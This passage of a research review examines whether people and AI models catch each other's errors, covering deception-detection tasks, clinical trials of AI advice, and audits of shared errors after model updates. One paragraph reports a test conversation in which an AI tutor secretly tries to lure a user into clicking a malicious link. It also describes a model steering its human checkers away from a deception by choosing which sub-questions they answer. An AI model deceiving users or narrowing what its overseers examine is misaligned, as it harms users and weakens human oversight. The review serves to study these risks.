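*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), used 1,886 items that tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. The judges were GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online. The researchers left out one set of questions that the model answered almost perfectly and reported results for 952 of the remaining items.

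The majority of people were right on 49.9% of these items, and the model was right on 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9%, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have corrected less than a third of the model's errors. The best practical rule for choosing got about four more items right than the model alone, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

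These figures may understate what people know independently of models. Xu and colleagues allowed their "unassisted" participants to use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of the overlap could therefore come from people repeating another model's answer. An audit of independent errors would have to prohibit these tools.

The researchers then took the items where the model was least confident and tested the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues later adapted. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers. In the other, the model split up the question and combined people's answers with its own into a final answer. The table shows the accuracy of individual people's answers, or of the final answers based on their help.

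| | No help | Two suggested answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, and people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But even a careful reader would gain less from suggestions that are less often correct. These people also didn't become less accurate where the model was wrong, unlike the raters in the later experiment by Shi and colleagues. The result is better evidence that the suggestions failed to help people catch mistakes than that they caused new ones.

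Splitting the question failed in a different way. The final answer was wrong on all 17 items about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A model can pass its blind spot on to people by choosing what they look at, even if it never shows them a verdict.

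### Who answers first, and what they see

Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgment in every case before seeing the model's. This is the easiest way to record independent verdicts. Doctors in the second group of the trial by Everett and colleagues did this. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So doctors who answered first could still benefit from the advice, but answering first didn't always protect a good answer. The trial compared scores, so it doesn't show whether doctors caught more of the model's errors when they answered before or after seeing its analysis.

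Answering first also doesn't protect people from gradually learning a model's bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first on every trial and still learned it. A hospital could keep a few clinicians from seeing the model's output and compare their answers with their colleagues'. This is untested and would be hard to maintain once most clinicians use such tools.

Showing people evidence without a verdict has had some testing, with mixed results. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results and selected passages helped people in one round but not in a later one. The gardening questions show why the choice of evidence matters. If the model selects the passages, people should also be able to see and search the full source.

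When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues want an independent second clinician to judge the case, because always deferring to one side would waste the other's independence. Their framework is conceptual, and they haven't tested this step. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, exactly one of the two judges is wrong in 140. If the second clinician chooses the right answer in a share $a$ of those cases, the number of errors left is

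$$15 + 140(1-a)$$

where the 15 are the joint errors. With $a$ at 80%, 43 errors remain, compared with 75 for the model alone and 95 for the first clinician alone. The second clinician has to be right in more than 57% of the disputed cases to beat the model alone, and these cases are probably harder than average. The joint errors remain unless the two wrong answers differ and the second clinician finds the right one.

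### Checking the overlap again after an update

An updated model can be more accurate overall but catch fewer human errors. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and propose a new audit after any important update. Suppose an update to the model in their example reduces its errors from 75 to 60 but raises the number it shares with the clinician from 15 to 30. The model would then correct only 65 of the clinician's 95 errors, down from 80. A hospital that tracked only the model's accuracy would miss this decline.

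Small changes would be hard to detect. If each audit used a different 1,000 cases, a rise from 15 to 30 joint errors would be barely distinguishable from chance, and a rise from 15 to 22 would not be distinguishable at all. Running the new version of the model on the original cases would give a more sensitive comparison, and the clinicians' saved verdicts could be reused, provided the cases had not entered the model's training data.

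Detecting changes in the clinicians, however, requires new cases on which they answer before seeing the model's output. Amoei and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in joint errors or a fall in the number of clinician errors that the model catches. They expect repeated audits to be hardest where vendors update their models often. Glickman and Sharot's experiment makes it plausible that clinicians would drift too, but 300 quick judgments of faces are weak evidence of how far they would drift over months of medical practice.

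### The price of independence

Keeping a good model's answer from a doctor can harm patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they received the model's analysis second, and 85% when they received it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored 87%.

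A model's advice can raise a doctor's overall accuracy while making the doctor worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and its advice makes a doctor 10 points more accurate on those cases and 40 points less accurate on the rest. The doctor's overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points. But if the doctor alone would have been right on half of the cases the model gets wrong, the doctor is now right on only a tenth of them.

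This trade-off may be worthwhile if the doctor makes the decision and the model advises, but it is a bad one if the doctor's job is to catch the model's mistakes. In a meta-analysis of clinical studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people and LLMs working together did not consistently outperform the LLM alone.

Rajpurkar proposes a compromise in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. His team found that advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident. But a clinician who is confidently wrong would never see advice that might have corrected the mistake. The plan also depends on the AI being more confident when it is right. On the deception tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence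 was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.
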